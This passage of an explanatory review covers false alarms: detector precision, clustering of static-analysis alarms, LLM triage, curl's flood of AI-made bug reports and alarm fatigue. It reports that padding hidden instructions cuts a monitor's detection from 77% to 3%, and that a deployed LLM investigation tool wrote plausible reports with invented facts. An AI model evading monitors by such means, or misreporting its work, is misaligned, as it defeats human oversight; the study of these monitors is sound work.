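Precision also depends on whether one counts records, sessions or attacks. Suppose Axelsson's detector judges single records instead of groups of ten, with the same false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. If it catches every attack record, it raises 20 real alarms and 10 false ones a day, so precision is still 67%. But the 20 real alarms come from two attacks. If the officer opens one investigation per attack and one per false alarm, only 2 of the 12 investigations (17%) concern a real attack.

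Counting attacks rather than individual records can also make the detector's task easier, because one alarm may be enough to reveal an attack that affects ten records. Suppose a strict threshold catches each record only 20% of the time. If the records are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The detector can therefore use a much stricter threshold than its detection rate per record would suggest. Axelsson named the choice of unit as a problem for future work.

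An AI agent's false alarm rate might be measured per attempt or per task, and false alarms add up over repeated attempts as they do over the steps of a run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will carry out hidden instructions. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt.

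Counting whole tasks instead of individual attempts leaves less data for setting the threshold. Gao's method requires 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below the target, which takes at least 59 independent safe tasks for a target of 5% and 29 for a target of 10%. On another benchmark, Gao had only 23, too few for either target. Counting every attempt separately would have raised that number without adding independent evidence.

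### How attackers respond

The formula for precision treats the base rate as fixed, but attackers may decide whether to attack based on their chance of getting caught. Suppose that an attacker gains *B* from an undetected attack and loses *L* if caught. If the detection rate is *d*, an attack is worthwhile only if (1 − *d*)*B* is greater than *dL*, so a detection rate above *B* / (*B* + *L*) deters the attacker. If the loss is four times the gain, a detection rate above 20% is enough.

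*The value of intrusion detection systems in information technology security architecture*, an economic analysis of firms and hackers, also finds that a detector deters hackers and benefits the firm when its detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on the hackers' costs and benefits. Below that value, the detector sustains hacking and leaves the firm worse off than it would be without one.

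Deterrence makes precision a poor measure of a detector's value. A detector that deterred every attacker would raise only false alarms, yet it would be working very well. If the firm then stopped examining the alarms, attacks would become worthwhile again.

Attackers can also change their methods to avoid detection. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text containing the hidden instructions, the detection rate of the system described above fell from 77% to 3%. The false alarms would remain, so at a 2% attack rate, precision would fall from 7.6% to about 0.3%. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether agents would still follow the instructions with the padding added.

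### Combining alarms and waiting

An operator can combine evidence from several alarms before acting. Ulvila and Gaffney considered two detectors that are equally good and make independent errors. The table applies their rates to the 43 attacks and 660,000 sessions in the 1998 test. The last column gives the total loss from misses and false alarms, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

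| When the operator responds | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm (no second detector) | 31 | 99 | 24% | 6,100 |
| Either of two detectors raises an alarm | 40 | 198 | 17% | 1,900 |
| Both detectors raise an alarm | 22 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 10,400 |

Requiring both alarms gives almost perfect precision but has the highest cost, because it misses 21 attacks a day. Responding to either alarm has the lowest precision but also the lowest cost. Requiring both is the better choice only if fewer than about one session in 400,000 is an attack. These figures assume that the two detectors raise false alarms independently. If the same unusual sessions set off both, requiring two alarms will remove far fewer false alarms.

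Ulvila and Gaffney also considered a detector that never raises a false alarm but, they assumed, catches only 30% of attacks, which makes it complete but not sound. Adding it to the better detector still cut the expected cost by about a third.

An operator with only one detector can wait for more evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a hacker, and the detector flags 70% of a hacker's sessions and 1% of an ordinary user's. After one flagged session, the chance that the user is a hacker is 0.7%. If false alarms are independent, a second flagged session in a row raises it to 33%, and a third to 97%. But the hacker can do more damage while the operator waits.

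In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) proposed balancing these costs with *waiting-time policies*, which specify how long to wait after an alarm before acting on it. They derived the optimal policy, which takes later decisions into account, but found that it would be difficult to use in many situations, so they also designed a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than several common policies, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of alarms. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) extends the approach to optimize the detector's settings along with the waiting time, which reduces the cost further.

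## What it costs to examine alarms and how their number is cut

### Time and money per alarm

The transcript example's figure of ten minutes per alarm is realistic for software. In *Effective Interactive Resolution of Static Analysis Alarms*, Zhang, Grigore and colleagues (2017) timed Java developers as they examined warnings of data races, in which two threads of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. They hired 44 developers and excluded four who got hidden test questions wrong. The other 40 took an average of 578 seconds per alarm.

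*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies BkCheck, an analyser that scans every code change in the advertising business of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. A developer examines each alarm, and a second reviewer examines those the developer judged false. The researchers collected 433 alarms from September 2024 to June 2025, covering the three most common kinds of error, and 328 (76%) were false. The share was highest for division by zero (88%) and lowest for access outside an array (59%). These figures exclude alarms on outdated code and alarms without enough context. With those included, more than 90% were false.

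Five employees (two developers and three reviewers) estimated that one round of examination takes about ten minutes. A false alarm takes two rounds, or 20 minutes, while a real one takes only the first. At that pace, examining the 433 alarms takes about 127 hours, or 72 minutes for each real error. If 90% of the alarms were false, each real error would take more than three hours to find.

In a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, the time varies more. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports, based on what operators said, that a first-line analyst spends about ten minutes on an alert that needs human attention. If the analyst passes it on, a second-line analyst may spend up to two hours on it. The paper assumes that half of the alerts are passed on, the further work takes two hours on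 average and an hour of labour costs $70. This gives about $80 per alert, including $12 for the first ten minutes.

For *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security operations centre of a large internet company, where hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remain after automatic filtering. They report, from a user study with ten practitioners, that examining an alert takes 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts a day would occupy about nine people full time. The paper gives the same range for the time its tool saves per case, so the examination time is only approximate.

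Precise figures are hard to get because security operations centres measure their work in different ways. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, note that there is no single standard for which measures a centre should use. A common measure is the time between starting and finishing an analysis, which can include hours when nobody was working on the alert.

### Grouping alarms that depend on each other

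When several alarms have the same cause, proving one false may prove the others false too. *Sound Non-Statistical Clustering of Static Analysis Alarms* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that finds such groups automatically and keeps the analyser's guarantee.

The following example is adapted from theirs. An array *a* has seven entries, at positions 0 to 6. A program gets a whole number *i* from the user and then reads four entries:

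```
p = a[i + 2]
q = a[i - 2]
r = a[i - 1]
s = a[i + 1]
```

The analyser has no information about *i*, so it raises an alarm at every read. The grouping algorithm first assumes that all four alarms are false, which means every read must stay inside the array. The first read does so only if *i* is between −2 and 4. The other three require *i* to be between 2 and 8, between 1 and 7, and between −1 and 5. Together, these conditions leave only the values from 2 to 4. The algorithm runs the analysis again with this range, and all four alarms disappear. It would have listed any remaining alarm for a person to examine.

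The algorithm then removes the assumptions one at a time. If all the alarms still disappear without the removed assumption, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, the algorithm puts the assumption back.

| Assumption withdrawn | Range of *i* under the remaining assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `a[i + 2]` is safe | 2 to 5 | Restored, because the read fails if *i* is 5 |
| `a[i - 2]` is safe | 1 to 4 | Restored, because the read fails if *i* is 1 |
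| `a[i - 1]` is safe | 2 to 4 | Discarded |
| `a[i + 1]` is safe | 2 to 4 | Discarded |

A person now has to examine only the first two alarms, which Lee and colleagues call *dominant*. If both are false, the other two must be false too.

The proof of soundness relies on the algorithm removing only states that would be errors at the alarm's line when it assumes that the alarm is false. If the alarm is false, the program never reaches those states, so the smaller set still over-approximates everything the program can do. If a dominant alarm turns out to be real, this reasoning no longer applies, and someone has to examine the alarms that depended on it.

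On 14 open-source C programs, the method cut the number of alarms to examine by 45%, from 5,518 to 3,057, if all the dominant alarms are false. At ten minutes per alarm, this would save about 410 hours of work. Grouping the alarms took 96 minutes of computing, compared with less than six minutes for the original analysis.

The reduction ranged from 14% on the search tool grep to 80% on a program called archimedes. Archimedes uses many arrays of the same fixed size and accesses them with the same variables, so checking one alarm often settles several others. Grep requests most of its memory while it runs, and the analyser usually can't determine how much. An interval cannot express that *i* is less than an unknown size, so the algorithm has nothing to remove. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second step that represents values as formulas, which accounts for 12 of the 45 percentage points.

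A faster algorithm makes all the assumptions at once and records which of them narrowed each range. It needs only one extra pass through the program, but it may keep an assumption that a later one makes unnecessary. In tests with intervals alone, it removed 20% of the alarms, compared with 32% for the slower algorithm, and was about 200 times faster.

Grouping often fails when two alarms are on different branches of a program. Suppose both branches read `a[i]`. Only one branch runs at a time, so proving one read safe does not prove the other safe. Muske, Talluri and Serebrenik (2018), in *Repositioning of Static Analysis Alarms*, replace such a pair with a single alarm, for instance just before the program branches. They do so only if the new alarm is false exactly when both original alarms are false, so no error goes unreported. They applied the method to 33,162 alarms from 20 programs,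 after grouping them with existing methods. It removed a further 7.25% of alarms in the median case and 20% at most.

### Asking a person about the causes

A programmer may know a fact that the analyser cannot work out, and one such fact can resolve many alarms. Zhang and colleagues built a tool called Ursa that prompts programmers for such facts. In their example, a simplified data race analysis raises 13 alarms on part of a file-transfer server, and nine of them are false. All nine come from three lines that set up a new object. The analysis assumes that other threads might already be using the object, although none can reach it yet.

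Chord, the full analyser on which Zhang and colleagues tested Ursa, has an option to ignore every race that involves setting up an object. This would remove the nine false alarms, but it would also hide real races in programs that share an object before it is ready. Ursa instead asks the programmer whether a particular line uses shared memory, and removes the alarms that depend on that line only if the answer is no. It chooses questions to maximise the expected number of alarms removed per question. The first answer removes five of the nine false alarms, the second three and the third one.

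On eight Java programs of 41,000 to 194,000 lines, Ursa removed an average of 74% of the false alarms, or about 12 for every question. The full server had 594 false alarms, and 18 questions removed 517 of them. In the timing study, the 40 programmers took an average of 265 seconds to examine a cause, less than half as long as for an alarm. At those speeds, the 18 questions would take about 80 minutes, while examining the 517 alarms would take 83 hours. Zhang and colleagues caution that measuring the total saving precisely would require a more rigorous user study. Ursa also helps much less when the alarms have few causes in common, and on one program it removed only 18% of the false alarms.

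The guarantee now depends on the programmer's answers. To measure the effect of mistakes, Zhang and colleagues reversed some answers at random. Of the server's 193 real alarms, Ursa lost none when 1% of the answers were wrong, about five when 5% were wrong, and about nine when 10% were wrong. Programmers who examined all the alarms directly and wrongly dismissed 10% of the real ones would lose about 19, so asking about causes does not appear to magnify mistakes. But Ursa's users still have to examine the remaining alarms and can make further mistakes there. Real mistakes, unlike random ones, may also concentrate on the questions that matter most.

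Muske and Khedker, in *Cause Points Analysis for Effective Handling of Alarms*, ask about values instead. For example, they ask whether a string typed by the user is always non-empty and shorter than 20 characters. If so, the alarms about a possible division by zero and a possible access outside an array both disappear. They report that this approach reduced manual effort by 23 to 72%, and by 42% on average. Its guarantee likewise depends on the answers.

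### Ranking alarms

Ranking puts the alarms most likely to be real first. Some methods use a statistical model to estimate how likely each alarm is to be real, and others also reorder the remaining alarms whenever a reviewer judges one. Ranking alone removes no alarms, so the guarantee still holds if reviewers read the whole list, but if they stop partway, they have no proof that the unread alarms are false.

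Lee and colleagues mention a commercial program in which only one of 273 alarms about memory overflow was a real error. Reading all of them at ten minutes each would take more than 45 hours. If a ranking put the real error in tenth place, a reviewer would find it in less than two hours, but would need about 44 more hours to read the remaining 263 alarms and confirm that there were no others.

Ranking therefore helps a team that is looking for bugs, but it changes only the order of the work for a team that has to clear every alarm, like the Airbus engineers. Such a team can still group the alarms and rank only the dominant ones.

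### Triage by language models

A language model can examine an alarm for a few cents or less. Du and colleagues gave the 433 Tencent alarms to four models from 2024 and 2025, asking about each alarm three times and using the majority answer. When they simply asked whether an alarm was false, the models discarded only 26 to 52% of the false alarms, along with 16 to 38% of the real ones.

Two hybrid methods, which combine a language model with program analysis, did much better. LLM4SA gives the model a large amount of code from around the suspicious line, including the functions that call it. It removed 84 to 96% of the false alarms but also discarded 14 to 35% of the real ones. LLM4PFA first extracts the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the error, and the model then checks whether the program can reach it. The table applies LLM4PFA's percentages to the 433 alarms.

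| Model used with LLM4PFA | False alarms removed (of 328) | Real alarms discarded (of 105) | Cost per alarm | Time per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 321 (98%) | 26 (25%) | $0.020 | 12.6 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 308 (94%) | 13 (12%) | $0.120 | 16.7 s |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 321 (98%) | 22 (21%) | $0.0056 | 16.1 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 312 (95%) | 15 (14%) | $0.0025 | 58.3 s |

*Recall*, the share of real alarms that the filter keeps, was therefore between 75 and 88%. Du and colleagues report that companies expect at least 90%. All the language-model methods they tested cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per alarm. Ten minutes of an analyst's time costs about a hundred times the higher figure.

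The real alarms that the filter discards matter much more than the price of the model. With Claude Opus 4, the filter saves about 103 hours of work on false alarms and loses 13 real errors, or about one for every eight hours saved. The filter is worthwhile only if the damage from a missed error is less than the cost of eight hours of work. GPT-4o removes 13 more false alarms than Claude Opus 4 but also loses 13 more real errors. It saves only about 20 minutes for each additional error lost, so it is almost certainly the worse choice.

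Adding a filter of this kind to a sound analyser makes the combined system unsound, because the filter can discard a real alarm and leave an empty list for a program that contains an error. At least one of the 467 alarms that Astrée first raised on the Airbus program was real, and a filter that discards 12% of real alarms would have had about a 12% chance of discarding it. This loss of soundness matters less for Tencent, because Du and colleagues do not claim that BkCheck is sound, only that its designers put catching errors ahead of avoiding false alarms.

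A language model can also save time without being allowed to discard alarms on its own. Du and colleagues suggest that it could replace one of the two rounds of human review. A developer would still examine all 433 alarms, the model would give a second opinion, and another person would look only at the cases where the model disagrees that an alarm is false. With Claude Opus 4, this would take about 76 hours instead of 127. Letting the model go first and discard alarms by itself would reduce the work to about 22 hours, but when the developer examines every alarm, a real error is missed only if the developer and the model both get it wrong.

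Du and colleagues report that the model's explanations also cut the time a reviewer needs per alarm from about ten minutes to three, even though some contain mistakes. At that speed, one person could examine all 433 alarms in 22 hours, the same time it takes when the model discards alarms by itself. But a convincing wrong explanation could lead the reviewer to dismiss a real error. A model could avoid this problem by writing a proof that an alarm is false and having a sound checker verify it, as the solvers for Linux kernel extensions do. A wrong proof would then waste some computing time but could not hide an error.

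Casoria and colleagues simulated the use of language models in security operations centres, including the time analysts spend checking a model's answers and redoing work it got wrong. Most of the simulated systems lost money. When analysts supervised the most accurate models, a centre could spend only about 10% of its normal operating costs on setting up the system and still be confident of breaking even. Without supervision, it could spend between 80 and 90%. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from removing the analysts' checks, which catch the model's mistakes.

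### Unfamiliar code and unreliable success rates

The Tencent study also tested the two hybrid methods on private code. Earlier evaluations had used open-source programs, which language models may have seen in training. The methods still worked well, but Du and colleagues think this was partly because most of BkCheck's alarms involve only short pieces of code. In the cases that every method got wrong, the function containing the alarm was on average 96 lines longer than in the dataset as a whole and had 21 more conditional statements. Newer models may cope better with long functions. The study covered only three kinds of error, mostly in C and C++ programs.

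Du and colleagues tested four older classifiers, trained on public collections of faulty code, on alarms at Tencent. Three classified only 36 to 44% of the alarms correctly. The fourth, LineVul, reached 76% accuracy only because it classified every alarm as false and 76% of them were. Its recall for true alarms was therefore zero.

A tool's own reports of success can be misleading. The internet company that worked with Li, Shen and colleagues already used a language model to trace attacks back to their origin. The tool reported a high success rate, but an audit found that only 64.7% of its investigations were correct. Many of the others were plausible reports with invented facts. The researchers replaced it with SherAgent, which takes less than four minutes and costs less than $0.10 per investigation. SherAgent has processed 53,849 alerts, and people check ten cases a day. More than 96% of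 the 980 investigations checked were correct, but at that rate as many as 2,000 of the total could be wrong.

### Vulnerability reports at curl

People outside a project can also raise alarms, and AI has made this much easier. The open-source program curl, which transfers data over networks, used to pay for reports of security flaws. During 2025 it received a growing number of worthless reports made with AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, the project first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments, offered since April 2019, would stop on 31 January.

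The worthless reports largely disappeared that spring, but the workload grew. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years. The project was confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, but this left more than five unconfirmed reports for each confirmed one. Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April listed seven new reports and one confirmed vulnerability. Many of the unconfirmed reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

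These reports are probably harder to dismiss than the earlier ones. Stenberg complains that each now runs to hundreds of lines, with long, convoluted explanations. The project cannot ignore them, partly because some of its developers have contracts to provide customers with secure releases. *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Stenberg says that by late May reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever.

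Precision had recovered, but there were so many more reports that the maintainers were under more pressure than before. Real reports also create more work than false ones, since the maintainers have to fix and announce each flaw. In an email of 12 June, Stenberg counted 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, up from 13 a week earlier.

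## Whether people stop responding after many false alarms

The hours of work in the previous section are based on the assumption that people examine the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. If they don't, violations can go ahead even though a sound check raises an alarm on every one. Psychologists call the tendency to respond less after false alarms the *cry wolf effect*, after the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore a real wolf.

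After many false alarms, people may respond late or not at all, or they may open every alarm but dismiss it without a proper look. Their managers may also switch the check off or loosen it to stop the false alarms. Researchers have timed late responses in laboratories and hospitals, and accident investigators have documented alarms that managers switched off. Careless review is harder to observe, and most claims about it are inferences.

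### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish *compliance*, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, the tendency to do nothing as long as no alarm sounds. A guard shows compliance by running to the door at every bell and reliance by reading a book between bells.

In theory, compliance and reliance should depend on different kinds of error. False alarms lower precision, so they should reduce compliance by making people slower to act on an alarm. They should not reduce reliance by making people watch more closely when the system is quiet, because only misses make silence less trustworthy. If people behaved this way, a sound check would let them concentrate on other work until an alarm sounded, however many of its alarms were false.

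### A laboratory experiment with both kinds of error

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the theory on 32 students who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to track a target that kept drifting away. They also watched a hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key if its value left a permitted range. The value left the range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

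The researchers divided the students into four groups. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and after each trial they saw whether they had answered correctly.

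The alarm that gave 32 false alarms worked like a sound but incomplete check. It missed no failures, and 40 of its 72 alarms were real, a precision of 56%. The table shows how quickly students responded to the failures that set off this alarm, or to the same failures if they were in the group without an alarm. It also shows their *sensitivity*, a measure of how well they told failures from normal trials.

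| Alarm | Response time | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Misses 32 failures | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Raises 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Students whose system gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as those with the perfect system. They were also slower and less accurate than students who had no alarm. They still confirmed 93% of the real alarms, along with 35% of the false ones, and the delay suggests that they checked the gauge each time before answering. Misses had no such effect on compliance. Students whose alarm missed most failures responded immediately every time it sounded.

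The result for reliance did not fit the theory. Dixon and colleagues measured how well students tracked the target early in each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average error was 243 in the group with false alarms, 182 in the group with misses, and about 100 and 130 in the other two. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, but students with false alarms clearly did worse than those with a perfect alarm. The students with false alarms were apparently watching the gauge while their alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure.

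Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The false alarms may have distracted the students. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may have damaged trust in the whole system. Or the students may have read the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm, but then one would expect faster responses, and theirs were slower.

Each group had only eight students, and the session lasted 40 minutes, with an alarm about every half-minute. Other experiments show the same basic effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, for instance, student pilots complied less as a traffic alarm became more prone to false alerts.

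### How closely responses follow precision

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) cites two laboratory studies from 1995 in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or to respond more slowly, when many were false. In one of them, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton describe this behaviour as *probability matching*, in which people act on roughly the same share of alarms as they expect to be real.

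Responding to alarms only as often as they are real, known as matching, is a poor strategy if people can't tell the alarms apart. Suppose that 10% of a sound check's alarms are real. Someone who acts on one alarm in ten, chosen roughly at random, will miss nine in ten violations, although the check itself misses none. Acting on every alarm is best if a miss is worse than nine false alarms, and acting on none is best if it is less bad than that, so matching is never better than both.

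The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment did much better than this, because they could look at the gauge. An alarm with low precision is therefore less dangerous if the person receiving it can check it quickly.

### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or another vital sign leaves a set range. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for a total of 210 hours, in an intensive care unit and on a general ward. They timed how long nurses outside the room took to enter or look in after an alarm.

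The researchers counted an alarm as *actionable* if it was correct and called for treatment or a consultation, and they avoided the term "false alarm". In intensive care, 76% of the alarms correctly reported the child's condition, but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, only 1% were actionable, so a nurse who went to every alarm would make about a hundred trips for each actionable one.

The researchers compared response times with the number of nonactionable alarms the same child's monitors had produced in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before half and three-quarters of the alarms had received a response.

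| Nonactionable alarms in the last two hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: three-quarters | Ward: half | Ward: three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, response times hardly changed for half of the alarms, but the slowest quarter of responses became much slower. Nurses there apparently still went to many alarms promptly and left others for an hour.

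The study does not prove that the earlier alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. The delays could also have caused some of the alarms. A loose sensor may keep setting off alarms until someone reattaches it, so a nurse who is slow to come for any reason will get more nonactionable alarms. And a nurse who has just seen that a child is well has good reason to finish another task first.

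A larger study led by Bonafide weakens the case further. It covered 551 hours of video, with 100 children and 38 nurses, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the average response took 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours was not associated with slower responses. The researchers suggested that years of exposure might matter more than the last few hours, but this is difficult to test because nearly every hospital nurse has had years of it.

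Response times did vary with other factors, which Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists as the severity of the condition, the number of patients per nurse, and fatigue. Nurses seem to judge how likely an alarm is to be serious before they decide how quickly to respond. On a ward where one alarm in a hundred matters, responding more slowly may be a sensible use of their time, although it will also delay help for the child who needs it.

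Other hospital studies are harder to interpret. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before an intervention based on the manual and 53% after it. These figures include late responses as well as alarms that nurses ignored, or silenced or switched off without investigating. Surveys such as *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* rely on nurses' own reports, which can show that they feel worn down by alarms but not how long they took to respond.

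### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control systems warn controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Some reports have partly blamed collisions on controllers who had learned to distrust these conflict alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for signs of this distrust in radar records of 495 alerts. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58% between control centres.

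At the centres with the most false alerts, Wickens and colleagues found neither slower responses to true alerts nor more true alerts without a response. Either would have suggested that false alerts made controllers complacent. Those centres did have more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that any of the extra ones were true. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion paper on 497 alerts at five facilities, reports that aircraft did not come too close more often where more alerts were false.

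A count of ignored alerts can be misleading, because many of the alerts may not have needed a response. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that for cruising aircraft, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They counted an alert as a nuisance if, for example, it ended within 20 seconds and no error followed, because a controller and pilot need at least that long to react.

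*Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a paper from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, gives more results from this research. In 67% of situations, controllers had acted before the alert. When they gave an instruction after the alert, such as a change of course, the median delay was about 88 seconds. The researchers thought that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. For the low-altitude warnings, which are usually more urgent, the delay was about 38 seconds.

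Precision was about the same for the students and the controllers, at 56% and 55%, so it cannot explain why only the students slowed down. A more likely explanation is that controllers watch the aircraft all day as their main task, so an alert usually concerns something they have already seen. The students had to turn away from another task and read a difficult gauge, and a nurse outside the room cannot see the patient at all. Wickens and colleagues found some support for this explanation in their data, where controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise.

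Someone who reviews flagged transcripts from an AI system is more like the nurse than the controller, because they have seen nothing of the case before the alarm. Such monitors can also be far less precise than the alerts in Wickens and colleagues' data, where 42% were true even at the worst centre. Conflict alerts can also fall well below that figure. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace were false. The evidence from the five American facilities does not show whether controllers would stay attentive when nearly every alert is false.

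### Security analysts and harmless true alarms

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes its title from one analyst's estimate that 99% of the alarms at a security operations centre were false, "but we still have to look at them". The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in Britain. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One practitioner said that about one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

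Analysts distinguished false alarms from *benign triggers*, where the tool correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the cause is legitimate. For example, a tool may report every computer with a vulnerable version of Java at a company that has knowingly decided to keep using it. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

Whether a benign trigger counts as a false alarm depends on the property being checked. When a tool flags a vulnerable version of Java that a company has chosen to tolerate, the alarm is real if the property is that no computer runs such a version, but false if the property is that nobody is attacking the network. Better analysis would not remove the alarm in either case, because the tool lacks information about the business, not the computer.

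Some alarms were plainly false. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it might catch a real attack.

An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not see false alarms as a significant problem. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because analysts will report far fewer false alarms if they don't count benign triggers.

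Analysts' trust depended on the source of an alarm as well as its precision. They had little respect for commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and whose reasoning was secret. They trusted alarms from rules they had written themselves for the network they were watching. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks also had reasons not to dismiss alarms. They worried about looking incompetent or facing fines, and one interviewee said that most were "afraid not to raise them to the customer". The false alarms then pass to the customer, who may be the one to stop responding.

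Alahmadi and colleagues warn that examining so many alarms can cause burnout and desensitisation, but they did not measure how quickly or how well anyone responded. Their main example of an ignored alarm comes from the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection system identified the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues think distrust of the alarms may have played a part, which is plausible, but a single incident is not enough to show why staff ignored the alarm.

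### Whether reviewers become careless

Measuring careless review requires knowing which alarms are real and seeing how people judge them. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) came close to this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*. They asked 12 employees of a security operations centre to judge alarms from their own workplace and explain each decision. The employees judged correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification.

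This could mean that they were guessing from experience without examining the evidence, or that they had learned to recognise patterns they couldn't put into words, as experts in many fields do. The score alone doesn't show which is true, because if most of the alarms were false, a tired reviewer could score well by calling every one false, as one classifier did at Tencent.

Moosmann and colleagues also did not compare people who had seen many false alarms with people who had seen few, so their results do not show that false alarms lead to careless review. An employer could test this by adding known real alarms to the normal queue and recording how many the reviewers catch at different levels of precision. Among these studies, Dixon and colleagues' experiment comes closest to such a test. Its students became slower and less accurate, but they worked for 40 minutes rather than months.

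### How many false reports developers accept

Software developers are usually free to ignore a bug finder, so companies that make such tools have paid close attention to when developers do. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, by the makers of the bug finder Coverity, says that when more than about 30% of reports are false, people ignore the tool and real bugs get lost among the false ones. Users who have stopped trusting the tool also dismiss complicated real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. The company aimed for less than 20% false reports from its established checks.

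*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter limit. At most 10% of the warnings shown during code review may be "effective false positives", meaning warnings on which the developer takes no positive action. A correct warning therefore counts as an effective false positive if developers don't care about it, while a wrong one doesn't if it prompts them to make the code clearer. By this definition, the security analysts' benign triggers would all count as false positives.

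Facebook's experience suggests that the timing of a warning can matter more than its precision. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first ran its analyser, Infer, overnight and gave developers a list of problems in existing code. Developers fixed almost none of them. When Infer instead commented on each change as the developer submitted it for review, developers fixed more than 70% of the reported problems, even though the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same. Distefano and colleagues explain that developers no longer had to return to code they had stopped thinking about, and that each warning reached the person who had written the change.

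The limits of 10, 20 and 30% come from the companies' experience, not from experiments that varied the share of false reports and measured the response. They also apply to people who are free to ignore a tool. The engineers at Airbus and the developers at Tencent had to deal with every alarm, although most were false. Few sound analysers could meet Google's limit on ordinary code, so their users will probably need to be under a similar obligation.

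### Alarms that managers switch off

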